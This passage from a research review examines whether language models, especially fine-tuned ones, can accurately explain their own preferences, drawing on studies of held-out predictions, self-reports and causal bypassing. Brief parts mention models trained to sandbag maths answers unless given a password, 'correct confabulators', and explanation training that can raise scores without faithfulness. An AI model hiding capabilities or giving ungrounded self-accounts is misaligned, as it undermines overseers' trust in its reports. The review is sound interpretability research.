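In January 2026, Hong and Roth published a direct comparison of ways to generate new questions for the same explanations. Three language models each wrote one set of questions, and four more sets came from controlled edits to the original question, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" or adding background facts. None of the models had edited preferences. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers, based on 100 questions of each kind.

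| Kind of new question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |

The explanations changed accuracy by at most six points, whereas the kind of question changed it by up to 46. A researcher who used only the questions written by language models would have concluded that the explanations did not help people, and one who added background facts would have found a modest benefit. With 100 questions of each kind, the differences in how much the explanations helped could easily be due to chance, but the differences in difficulty are too large to be.

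The participants didn't notice how little the explanations helped, and their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

When language models were the predictors, the best kind of question depended on which model was predicting. Replacing a key term gave the weaker predictor its largest gain in four of six comparisons. For the stronger predictor, changing the quantifier was among the most reliable choices. Adding background facts worked much less well for the stronger predictor, which was already right on 63% of those questions without an explanation.

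The kind of question also affected how well explanations kept predictors from repeating the model's first answer. On questions written by language models, explanations written after a wrong first answer made predictors 24 to 30 points less likely to repeat it. On the controlled edits, the same explanations reduced repetition by at most 15 points, and in one case slightly increased it.

### Items the predictor gets wrong

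Another option is to test only on items that the predictor gets wrong without the explanation. These items are attractive because they leave the most room for improvement, and after an unusual edit, many of them will be ones where the edit changed the model's choice. Researchers can also use them to train models to explain themselves.

But this selection makes even useless explanations look good. By design, the predictor gets every selected item wrong without an explanation, so an explanation that confuses it into guessing at random raises accuracy from zero to 50%, and the explanation "the opposite of what you would expect" raises it to 100%.

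If the held-out items are chosen because a predictor got them wrong, it can appear to improve on them even without seeing an explanation. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for 40 two-choice items and gets 20 wrong. If the researcher keeps only those 20 and lets it toss again, it will get about 10 right, an apparent gain from 0% to about 50%. Selecting the items with one predictor and measuring the baseline with another reduces this effect, but the two may share the same common-sense errors. Including items that the predictor gets right lets the researcher check whether the explanation causes new mistakes.

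### Items the model proposes

Researchers can also ask the model what would have changed its choice and then test its answer, as in the earlier example of the edited CV. A model that chose a small flat might reply that it would have picked the larger one if the small one had been much noisier. Several studies have tried this with models whose preferences had not been edited, mostly on factual judgements.

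Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models whether a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could ask about all of them and find exactly where each model's answer switched. They did the same with simplified data on income and heart disease.

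When the models could propose any change, the change nearly always worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. Across the house data, its proposals overshot the switching point by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance between two houses. Such proposals show only that the model predicts high prices for very large houses, which readers would already expect.

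When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, the models overcorrected, often proposing changes too small to alter their answers. On the income data, the share of proposals that changed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36%, so a reader who believed the proposals would have wrongly expected many answers to change. Across all the models and datasets, only 15% of proposals were the smallest that would have worked.

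Inconsistent answers don't seem to explain the failures. When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the reason either, at least for the strongest models, since o3 always identified the closest of four houses. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answer. Telling the model to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

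Other studies suggest that how often a model's proposed edits change its own answer varies with the task and the model. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. Between 33% and 90% of proposed edits produced the intended answer on decisions such as whether to grant a loan, but at most 13% did on school mathematics problems. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models did better on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, perhaps because their test also required the edit to be as small as possible.

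Leaving the earlier conversation visible when the model answers the new item can change the result greatly. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, it raised one Mistral model's success rate on mathematics problems from 0% to 86%. Researchers should therefore start a new conversation for the new item. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiment, asking the model to name its reasons before it proposed a change made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to change the model's answer.

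A case that the model proposes is part of its explanation, so it isn't strictly a held-out item, but it is still worth checking. With the weights used above, if one flat is smaller by 0.4, the model should switch from it to the other once the smaller flat is less quiet by more than 0.2. A model that says it would switch at a difference of 0.9 is correct but has chosen an easy case, while one that says it would switch at 0.05 has mispredicted its own choice.

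### An item set for a preference edit

The held-out set below is a suggestion based on these problems, and none of the studies used it. The researcher would write a large pool of pairs before reading any explanation, varying the attributes independently, and would run the model on every pair before and after the edit. The table shows which pairs to draw from the pool for a model edited to prefer small, quiet flats.

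| Part of the set | Example | What wrong predictions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changed items | A large flat and a small one, otherwise alike | The explanation describes the old preferences |
| Unchanged items | A bright flat and a dark one of the same size | The explanation exaggerates the edit or amounts to "the opposite of before" |
| Trade-offs | A small, noisy flat and a large, quiet one | The explanation names the right attributes but not their relative importance |
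| Irrelevant attributes | A small flat far from good schools and a large one near them | The explanation cites something that doesn't affect the choice |
| Other settings | Two hotel rooms, with size and noise stated | The explanation makes the preference sound broader or narrower than it is |

The last three parts should each include both changed and unchanged items. The trade-offs should fall on both sides of the point where the model switches its choice, but not so close to it that the model's answer varies between attempts.

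The pool also has to be large enough to contain the changed items. Since the edit in the opening example changed 30% of choices, the researcher would need roughly 670 pairs to find 200 changed ones.

Choices between hotel rooms need a separate score because the edit may have changed only the model's choices between flats. If the model now picks small flats but still picks large hotel rooms, the explanation "I like small places" is inaccurate, even though it predicts the choices between flats as well as the accurate explanation, "I like small flats", does.

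## Whether explanations follow the edit or the old preferences

A model edited to choose small flats may still describe the preference for large ones that it learned from human writing. To find out which preference its explanation describes, researchers need an edit whose result nobody could guess.

Ordinary preferences are too easy to guess to show whether a model's explanations describe its own priorities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked unedited models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones. In 61.0% of cases, the model named the attribute that the formula identified as decisive. When the researchers replaced one attribute of the drugs with the symmetry of the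 packaging, the models named symmetry in fewer than 1% of answers. Anyone would guess that a drug's efficacy matters more than its packaging, so the models could have been describing most people's priorities rather than their own.

Random preferences avoid this problem. If a researcher draws each weight at random between −100 and 100, guessing from common human tastes, or from their opposites, gets the sign right for half the attributes on average, and for all five attributes of a flat about once in 32 draws. Reversing a common taste would be a weaker test, because a model could pass by claiming to want the opposite of what most people want.

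### Weights that the training never stated

Plunkett and colleagues gave each of their 100 characters random weights of this kind. One character, Jason Bourne, chooses between central vacuum systems that differ in suction, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. If Bourne's weights favour a noisy machine with a short hose, the model can only have learned this from the 50 example choices in its training.

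The table shows the correlations, with 95% intervals for the two that involve reports.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and the edited model's behavioural weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The edited model's reported and behavioural weights | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| The unedited model's reported weights and the edited model's behavioural weights | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

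The edited models' reports clearly reflected the new preferences. If the models had kept much of their old preferences, they could have used common sense to describe that part of their choices, but the figure of 0.10 for GPT-4o suggests that little of the old preferences remained.

Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the behavioural weights. Some of the shortfall is probably measurement error, since 50 choices give a rough estimate of five weights. The rest could come from the old preferences or from imprecise knowledge of the new ones. Comparing the edited model's errors with the unedited model's reports would help distinguish these causes, because errors caused by the old preferences should be biased towards ordinary human preferences.

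In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt most claims that models can report on their internal states, but they call this experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They accept that the models could not have relied on common sense or looked back at their own choices. They also point out that an observer with enough of a model's choices could estimate the same weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The reports therefore contain information that isn't in the prompt but that an outsider could still obtain.

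The timing of the question may matter too. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open model, its choices started following the edit long before its reports did.

### Practice at reporting

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the edited models to report their weights accurately, using requests for ratings paired with the correct answers for 50 of the characters. They then asked for ratings for the other 50 characters, whose weights the models had learned only from choices. They swapped the two halves, repeated the process and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and behavioural weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

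Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct answers in this training, even though the behavioural weights would have described the models' choices more accurately. They did so because the models' departures from the targets probably reflected common sense. If they had trained the models on behavioural weights, the models could have improved just by shifting every report slightly towards typical human preferences.

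A third experiment tested whether the practice also helped with unedited preferences. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would choose, without having been trained on what those characters would like. After practice on the original characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned more than how to repeat the weights instilled by fine-tuning.

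This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because another model could probably guess many of the weights by common sense. A model's idea of what Valjean wants from a cereal comes from the same human writing that other models learn from. The improvement on random preferences is harder to explain by common sense.

### What the correlations imply for prediction

The percentages in the table are rough estimates of how often a predictor would be right, calculated from these correlations with the angle formula. They are not results from the paper.

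| What the predictor is given | Correlation with edited GPT-4o's behavioural weights | Estimated correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited model's report | 0.10 | 53% |
| The edited model's report | 0.54 | 68% |
| The edited model's report after practice | 0.74 | 77% |
| The target weights | 0.84 | 82% |

By this estimate, a developer who chose the target weights would predict the model's choices better from those weights than from the model's report, even after practice. The report would be more useful when the developer doesn't know exactly what the training taught, for example after training on thousands of users' ratings.

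The estimate is uncertain partly because the paper pools the weights of all 100 characters into one correlation. If the reports were equally good for every character, a predictor would be right about 68% of the time. The correlation could be the same if the reports were perfect for slightly more than half of the characters and uninformative for the rest, but the predictor would then be right about 77% of the time.

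### Broad tendencies in words

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier experiment in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that used words as well as numbers. Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing the behaviour, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one exchange in which a model was asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

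Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests with open models. They trained one model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word without saying it themselves. They then asked the models direct questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety. The fine-tuned models described their behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about code, and 68% to 72% about the secret word.

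"Risk-seeking" doesn't appear to have been a default answer. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered a model with a vector taken from the insecure-code training, only about 11% of its answers about risk counted as correct.

These answers are closer to a free-text explanation than five ratings are, but even perfectly accurate answers would not make the models' choices easy to predict. A reader who knows that a model likes risk can guess that it will take an even chance of $100 over a certain $50, but not whether it would also take the gamble over a certain $70. A guess about a broad tendency is also right half the time, because the tendency has only two directions, while a report of five random weights is very unlikely to be right by luck.

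### Edits made by steering

Steering can change a model's choices without changing how it describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models to take more or less risk. They measured the models' choices in a card game and a balloon game, where continuing for a larger reward raises the chance of losing. They also gave the models two questionnaires designed for people, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

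The researchers built some of the steering vectors from a model's own decisions, by comparing its internal activity when it took more risk with its activity when it took less. They built others from descriptions of people who enjoy risk or have a particular personality. They compared each vector with random ones to rule out chance effects. The vectors based on decisions clearly changed the models' play in all 16 tests but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. The vectors based on descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none of 40.

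A developer who used the decision-based vectors and then gave the model a questionnaire would mostly see the old preferences. Those answers may still be accurate. Only 7% of the vectors' effect carried over from one game to the other, so a model that had become reckless in the card game was much the same elsewhere and could correctly describe itself as cautious in general. Asking the model how it plays the card game would be a fairer test.

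Bozoukov and colleagues got a different result with steering. When they trained a vector to make a model choose risky lotteries, all its answers to their questions described the new tendency. They used different models from Kocielnik and colleagues, found the vector in a different way, and asked questions much closer to the choices the vector affected. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

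### How well people report their own weights

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with people, and give 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people between reported and actual weights. That figure comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which Americans made 100 choices between two homes or two films and then reported how much each of nine attributes had mattered. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films.

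About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were 0.75 and 0.82. Before seeing the results, decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44.

The comparison between people and models is slightly unfair to both. People had just made their choices and could remember them, while the models could not see theirs. The human figures are also averages of each person's correlation, whereas the models' figures pool all the characters. Morris and colleagues also report a regression across all participants, which is closer to the models' measure and gave 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. By that measure, GPT-4o was about as accurate before its practice as people choosing films, and as accurate after it as the better group choosing homes.

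Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of another participant's choices and paid them a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the deciders' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This suggests that people have some privileged access to their reasons, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson's experiments seemed to show. The experiments on edited preferences did not include this comparison.

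### Limits of the evidence from ratings

Plunkett and colleagues tested only linear preferences, in which an extra square metre counts the same however noisy the flat is. A real preference might include a rule, such as rejecting any flat above a certain threshold. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes in the standard way, while the rest used shortcuts. People were also much worse at identifying their method than their weights, and only 35% to 47% got the method completely right. An edited model might have similar trouble describing a rule, even if it can accurately rate how much each attribute matters.

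The request for ratings also named all five attributes, including noise level, so the model only had to rate how much each one matters and in which direction. Without that list, a free-text explanation might omit noise or mention good schools nearby, which never affected the model's choices. But it could also include a rule about bars that five numbers can't express.

Finally, the models were choosing for characters, so a report about Macbeth's taste in condos may be more like a fact about a fictional person than a description of the model's own preference. This may not matter much, because the researchers have since found similar results in similar experiments where the models chose for themselves.

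### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a separate predictor an edited model's free-text reasons and tested the predictions on held-out choices. The closest studies each lack part of this design. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), for example, trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It then trained an add-on that makes the copies describe their behaviour in words. The study used a language model to grade the descriptions from 1 to 10 for accuracy, but did not use them to predict what the copies would do.

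| Study | Edited preference | Free-text explanation | Predictor forecasts new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | Yes | No, five ratings | No |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Yes, a broad tendency | Mostly one word or a number | No |
| *Introspection Adapters* | Various trained behaviours | Yes | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | No, trained only to explain | Yes | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

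Plunkett and colleagues have published their characters, code and data, which provide much of the material for the missing experiment. An easy first step would be to have a predictor forecast the models' 5,000 choices after the edit from the models' ratings. That would replace the estimate of 68% with a measurement.

In the full experiment, the researchers would ask the edited model to explain in a paragraph how Macbeth chooses between condos, without listing the attributes. A predictor would read the paragraph and forecast the model's choices on 50 new pairs, including some where the edit had changed the choice. The researchers would repeat this for all 100 characters, and would also have the predictor forecast choices on the same pairs after reading other texts instead of the explanation.

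| What the predictor reads instead | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How far common sense gets the predictor |
| The unedited model's explanation | Whether the edited model has stopped describing the old preferences |
| An explanation from a model edited with different random weights | Whether the explanation helps only by warning that the preferences are odd |
| An explanation by an unedited copy that has read the 50 training choices | Whether an outsider with the same evidence could do as well |
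| The edited model's five ratings | How much information is lost or gained in prose |
| The behavioural weights, written out as prose | How well the predictor can use an accurate explanation |

Giving the unedited copy the same evidence is easy here, because each preference comes from only 50 choices, which fit into a prompt.

If the paragraphs were as informative as the ratings, the predictor should be right about 68% of the time, compared with about 53% when it uses the unedited model's explanation. A hundred characters would be enough to detect this difference, because even if accuracy varied across characters with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be only about two points.

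## Whether an accurate report comes from the same computation as the choice

A model edited to prefer small flats may accurately report that preference even if the computation behind its choices plays no part in producing the report. The training could have changed both how the model chooses and how it describes itself, and the two would then agree only because the same training produced them. A prediction test can't distinguish this model from one whose report depends on the preference, because both give the same explanation and make the same choices.

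### Causal bypassing

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) want self-reports to be *grounded*, meaning that a report depends causally on the state it describes. Researchers usually test for this by intervening on the state and checking whether the report changes too. But the intervention may affect the report without going through the state, which Morris and Plunkett call *causal bypassing*. In their example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also leave it with a stored fact, "I am risk-seeking". If its taste for risk disappeared, the stored fact would remain and the model would still report that it is risk-seeking.

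The objection applies to Plunkett's own earlier experiment with random weights. It also applies to work by Betley, Bao and colleagues, who said it was unclear whether the reports depended on the behaviour or whether the same training data had produced both separately.

Edits made by steering have the same problem. Bozoukov and colleagues needed only one steering vector to make a model describe itself as risk-seeking, but such a vector might make words about risk more likely regardless of the question. They also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. We would expect this if each edit came with its own self-description, but a general mechanism reading two different preferences could produce the same result.

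To rule out bypassing, researchers need an intervention that changes the state and has no other plausible way of making the report accurate. Morris and Plunkett thought an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic met this condition. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a Claude model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Capital letters have nothing to do with being injected, so the pattern seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" directly. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post objected that the model might say yes just to create an opening to talk about the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model answering no could also name a concept, and got similar results.

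However, Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying its cause. Preference edits are even harder to test this way, because the text used to train a model on choices between flats contains the same words that the model later uses to explain its choices.

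Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, demonstrated bypassing directly in a case much simpler than a preference. They trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its own neurons was at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports followed the neuron's activity closely. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for neurons in late layers matched the new value no better than chance, unless the word came at the end of the text. The model had learned to report from other signals that usually accompanied the neuron's activity.

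When Tang and colleagues also overwrote the value during training and taught the model to report the new value, most of the bypassing disappeared. They trained the model on reports, which the first experiment on random preferences did not do, and this training may make bypassing more likely. Still, their results show that reports can be very accurate on ordinary inputs without depending on the thing they describe.

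### What an outsider could find out

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can causally depend on an internal state without being introspective. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the report depends on the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

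Reports of edited preferences may fail this standard even when they are accurate and grounded. For each character, Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports but needed only 16 one-letter choices to estimate the weights behind the model's decisions. An outsider could collect those choices with less computation than the reports took. A single report might take less computation than 16 choices, so the comparison depends partly on how accurate one report is.

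Song, Lederman and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models each write a sentence and judge whether their own *sampling temperature* was high or low. This setting controls how random a model's wording is. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models given the same sentence. Their answers seemed to reflect what high-temperature text usually looks like rather than any special information the models had about themselves.

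### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by comparing how well two models predicted the behaviour of one of them. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then tested both models on sets of prompts not used in training. Neither model could write out reasoning before answering. If Llama knew only what the training examples revealed about it, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's answers at least as well as Llama did. The researchers also ran the test with the roles reversed.

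| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether Llama gives in to a hint or a challenge | 74.5% | 76.5% |

Each model was clearly better at predicting its own short answers than another model was. Extra training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But Llama had no advantage in predicting whether a hint, or a question such as "Are you sure?", would change its answer. Models also did no better than a simple guess at predicting details of their longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

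Later papers describe this study in conflicting ways because its results were mixed. Song, Lederman and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models, which is true of the main experiment. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no privileged access, but that describes the test with hints and challenges. In their own work, cross-trained models matched the self-trained ones.

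Another of Binder and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a preference edit. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which also changed its responses to other prompts. They did not train it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had only partly followed the change.

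Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its answer internally and then reporting the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures with long responses, which a model can't work out before it starts writing. It would also mean that accurate predictions don't show that the model can explain its choices, because a model could forecast its choice between two flats by simulating it, without identifying whether size or quiet decided it. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would give the model privileged access, but deny that it would show that the model monitors its own states.

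A model's advantage in predicting itself might also come from similarity, since every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities that each model assigned to the sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted, even when the comparison included models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. None of the models had been trained to predict itself, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' main finding, but it does suggest a control that their experiment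 lacked.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report evidence of privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, but one of their comparisons suggests that similarity between models also matters. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B's scored 70.3, and the older Llama-3-8B's scored 77.0. A closely related model could therefore describe Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B could.

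Other recent comparisons found no advantage for a model reporting on itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own measured behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same records. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage after training, and success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether it was reporting on itself.

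Researchers could create a closely related outside model by repeating the preference edit on the same original model with a different random seed.

### Choices that change before reports do

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by examining what happens inside an edited model. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters with randomly drawn preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done. The training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to each layer, and included no reports. The table compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same training run. Its last row is a rough estimate from the angle formula and does not come from the paper.

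| Measure | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of target and behavioural weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of behavioural and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Estimated correct predictions from the report | 58% | 81% |

At the earlier checkpoint, the choices were already close to the target, but the reports were still poor. Over the next 2,000 steps, the choices improved slightly and the reports improved greatly, although the model was still training only on choices.

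Before this training, the model's reports matched its choices moderately well, probably because both followed common sense. When the edit changed the choices, this agreement collapsed. In an experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes, all learned to choose almost equally well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the 32B model's reports began to match its choices again.

The reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up opposite to their choices, so a reader who trusted them would probably do worse than chance. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation. Lingering old preferences wouldn't explain it, because the targets were random.

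The 32B model's success also depended on its training settings. The researchers tried 15 combinations and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. So 0.83 is what training on choices alone can achieve, and a typical edit may do worse.

### Where the model stores the preference

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), each working on the output of earlier ones. Atkinson and colleagues used *layer ablation* to find where in the stack the new preferences entered. They switched off the adapter in more and more layers, starting from either end, and measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. The important layers came five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint with accurate reports than in the one with poor reports. The researchers suggest that the model can describe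 a preference only if the preference is available early enough for its existing language abilities to use.

The researchers tested this idea by *layer freezing*, which means training only some layers so that the preferences have to be stored there. Qwen3-14B's reports were poor when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The correlation between choices and targets was still at least 0.75 in those three cases.

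Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, which might have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers froze the early layers and trained only the later ones. The reports were then either unrelated to the choices or opposed to them, so the location of the trained layers mattered. A developer who wants usable explanations might therefore get more accurate reports by restricting an edit to the early layers, without training the model to explain anything.

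The 14B experiment also suggests why the smaller models' reports were reversed. The 14B model showed a similar reversal when all its layers were trained. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that it learned the preferences in two forms, an early one that supports accurate reports and a late one that doesn't, and that the 4B and 8B models learned only the late one.

### Comparing the two computations

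The same early layers could still contain a preference and a separate statement about it, so Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports used the same parts of the adapter. They trained two small adapters for each of 32 new characters, one on the early checkpoint and one on the late checkpoint. Both adapters in each pair learned from the same choices and made good decisions, but only the ones on the late checkpoint gave accurate reports.

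The researchers then used *attribution patching* to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributes to the model's output. They turned the adapter up in steps from off to full strength and assigned each part a share of the resulting change. They did this separately for choices and reports, which produced two lists of scores for each adapter. The cosine between the lists, called *attribution similarity*, is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

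Attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. In the models with accurate reports, layer 38 mattered most for both choices and reports. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reports and layer 49 for choices.

Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers also ran a cross-task check. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depended on some of the same weights, though a single matrix can hold more than one piece of information.

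In this comparison, all 32 accurate models were built on one checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones on another, so anything else that changed between those checkpoints could have contributed to the difference. Comparing characters within a single model avoids this problem. At checkpoint 1,000, some characters' reports were much more accurate than others, but the correlation between accuracy and attribution similarity was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Attribution similarity therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

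The scores also overlap too much to classify individual models reliably. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without drawing on the computation that produces its choices.

A partial replication with Google's Gemma 4 models supports the finding about layers. Among 15 training runs on a small model and a 31B model, only runs of the 31B model produced both good choices and accurate reports. The accurate 31B model that the researchers examined stored its preferences in early layers, as Qwen had. But in these runs, reports either improved at the same time as choices or stayed poor, rather than improving later.

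### When to ask for the explanation

A developer who tested the 32B Qwen model at either checkpoint 1,000 or checkpoint 3,000 would find that the edit had worked. They would conclude that the model could explain its new preferences only if they tested the later checkpoint. Checking the choices therefore doesn't show whether the reports are accurate, and a poor report may mean only that the training stopped too early. Researchers can check for this by asking for explanations at several points during an edit, though the Gemma runs suggest that more training won't always improve the reports.

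It also matters whether the model can reason before it reports. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32B model write out its reasoning during testing, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, and they had trained the model without written reasoning. The model may have imagined some choices and looked for a pattern in them, as an outsider would. In that case, reasoning could make its explanations more accurate without giving it any more privileged access to how it chooses.

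### When only the forecasts matter

A developer who only needs to predict the model's choices can use an accurate explanation, whatever computation produced it. If the explanation predicts choices between held-out flats, it will also predict choices between other flats of the same kind.

The origin of an accurate report is more likely to matter on items unlike those the developer has checked. Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't give a model a stored fact about its behaviour in every situation, while a grounded report could in principle stay accurate in new ones. Results from Tang and colleagues, who trained their models on English web text, support this. Teaching the models to report overwritten values helped only a little on English Wikipedia but more on Bengali text, where ordinary training had produced less accurate reports.

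Grounding also has limits. Tang and colleagues' models could not report on neurons or layers that were not included in their training. Binder and colleagues' models learned to predict their own short answers but did not consistently improve on most other tests of self-knowledge. So even a grounded explanation of how a model chooses flats might be a poor guide to how it chooses hotel rooms.

An explanation also needs a new test whenever the model changes. If someone steers the edited model back towards large flats, an explanation based on a stored fact may still describe a preference for small ones.

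## What happens when models are trained to explain themselves

A developer can train an edited model to explain its choices better. Plunkett and colleagues did this with ratings, where they knew the correct answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers for explanations in prose. Training can instead reward an explanation if someone who reads it can predict the model's next choice. The same prediction test is then used both to train the model and to check the result, so the score can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful. The model may learn wording that suits one predictor, or its choices may change until they fit its explanations.

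### Rewarding reasoning that helps a predictor

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded the reasoning that models write before they answer. The models had no edited preferences. The method uses pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the two questions are identical except that the first contains a planted hint, or cue.

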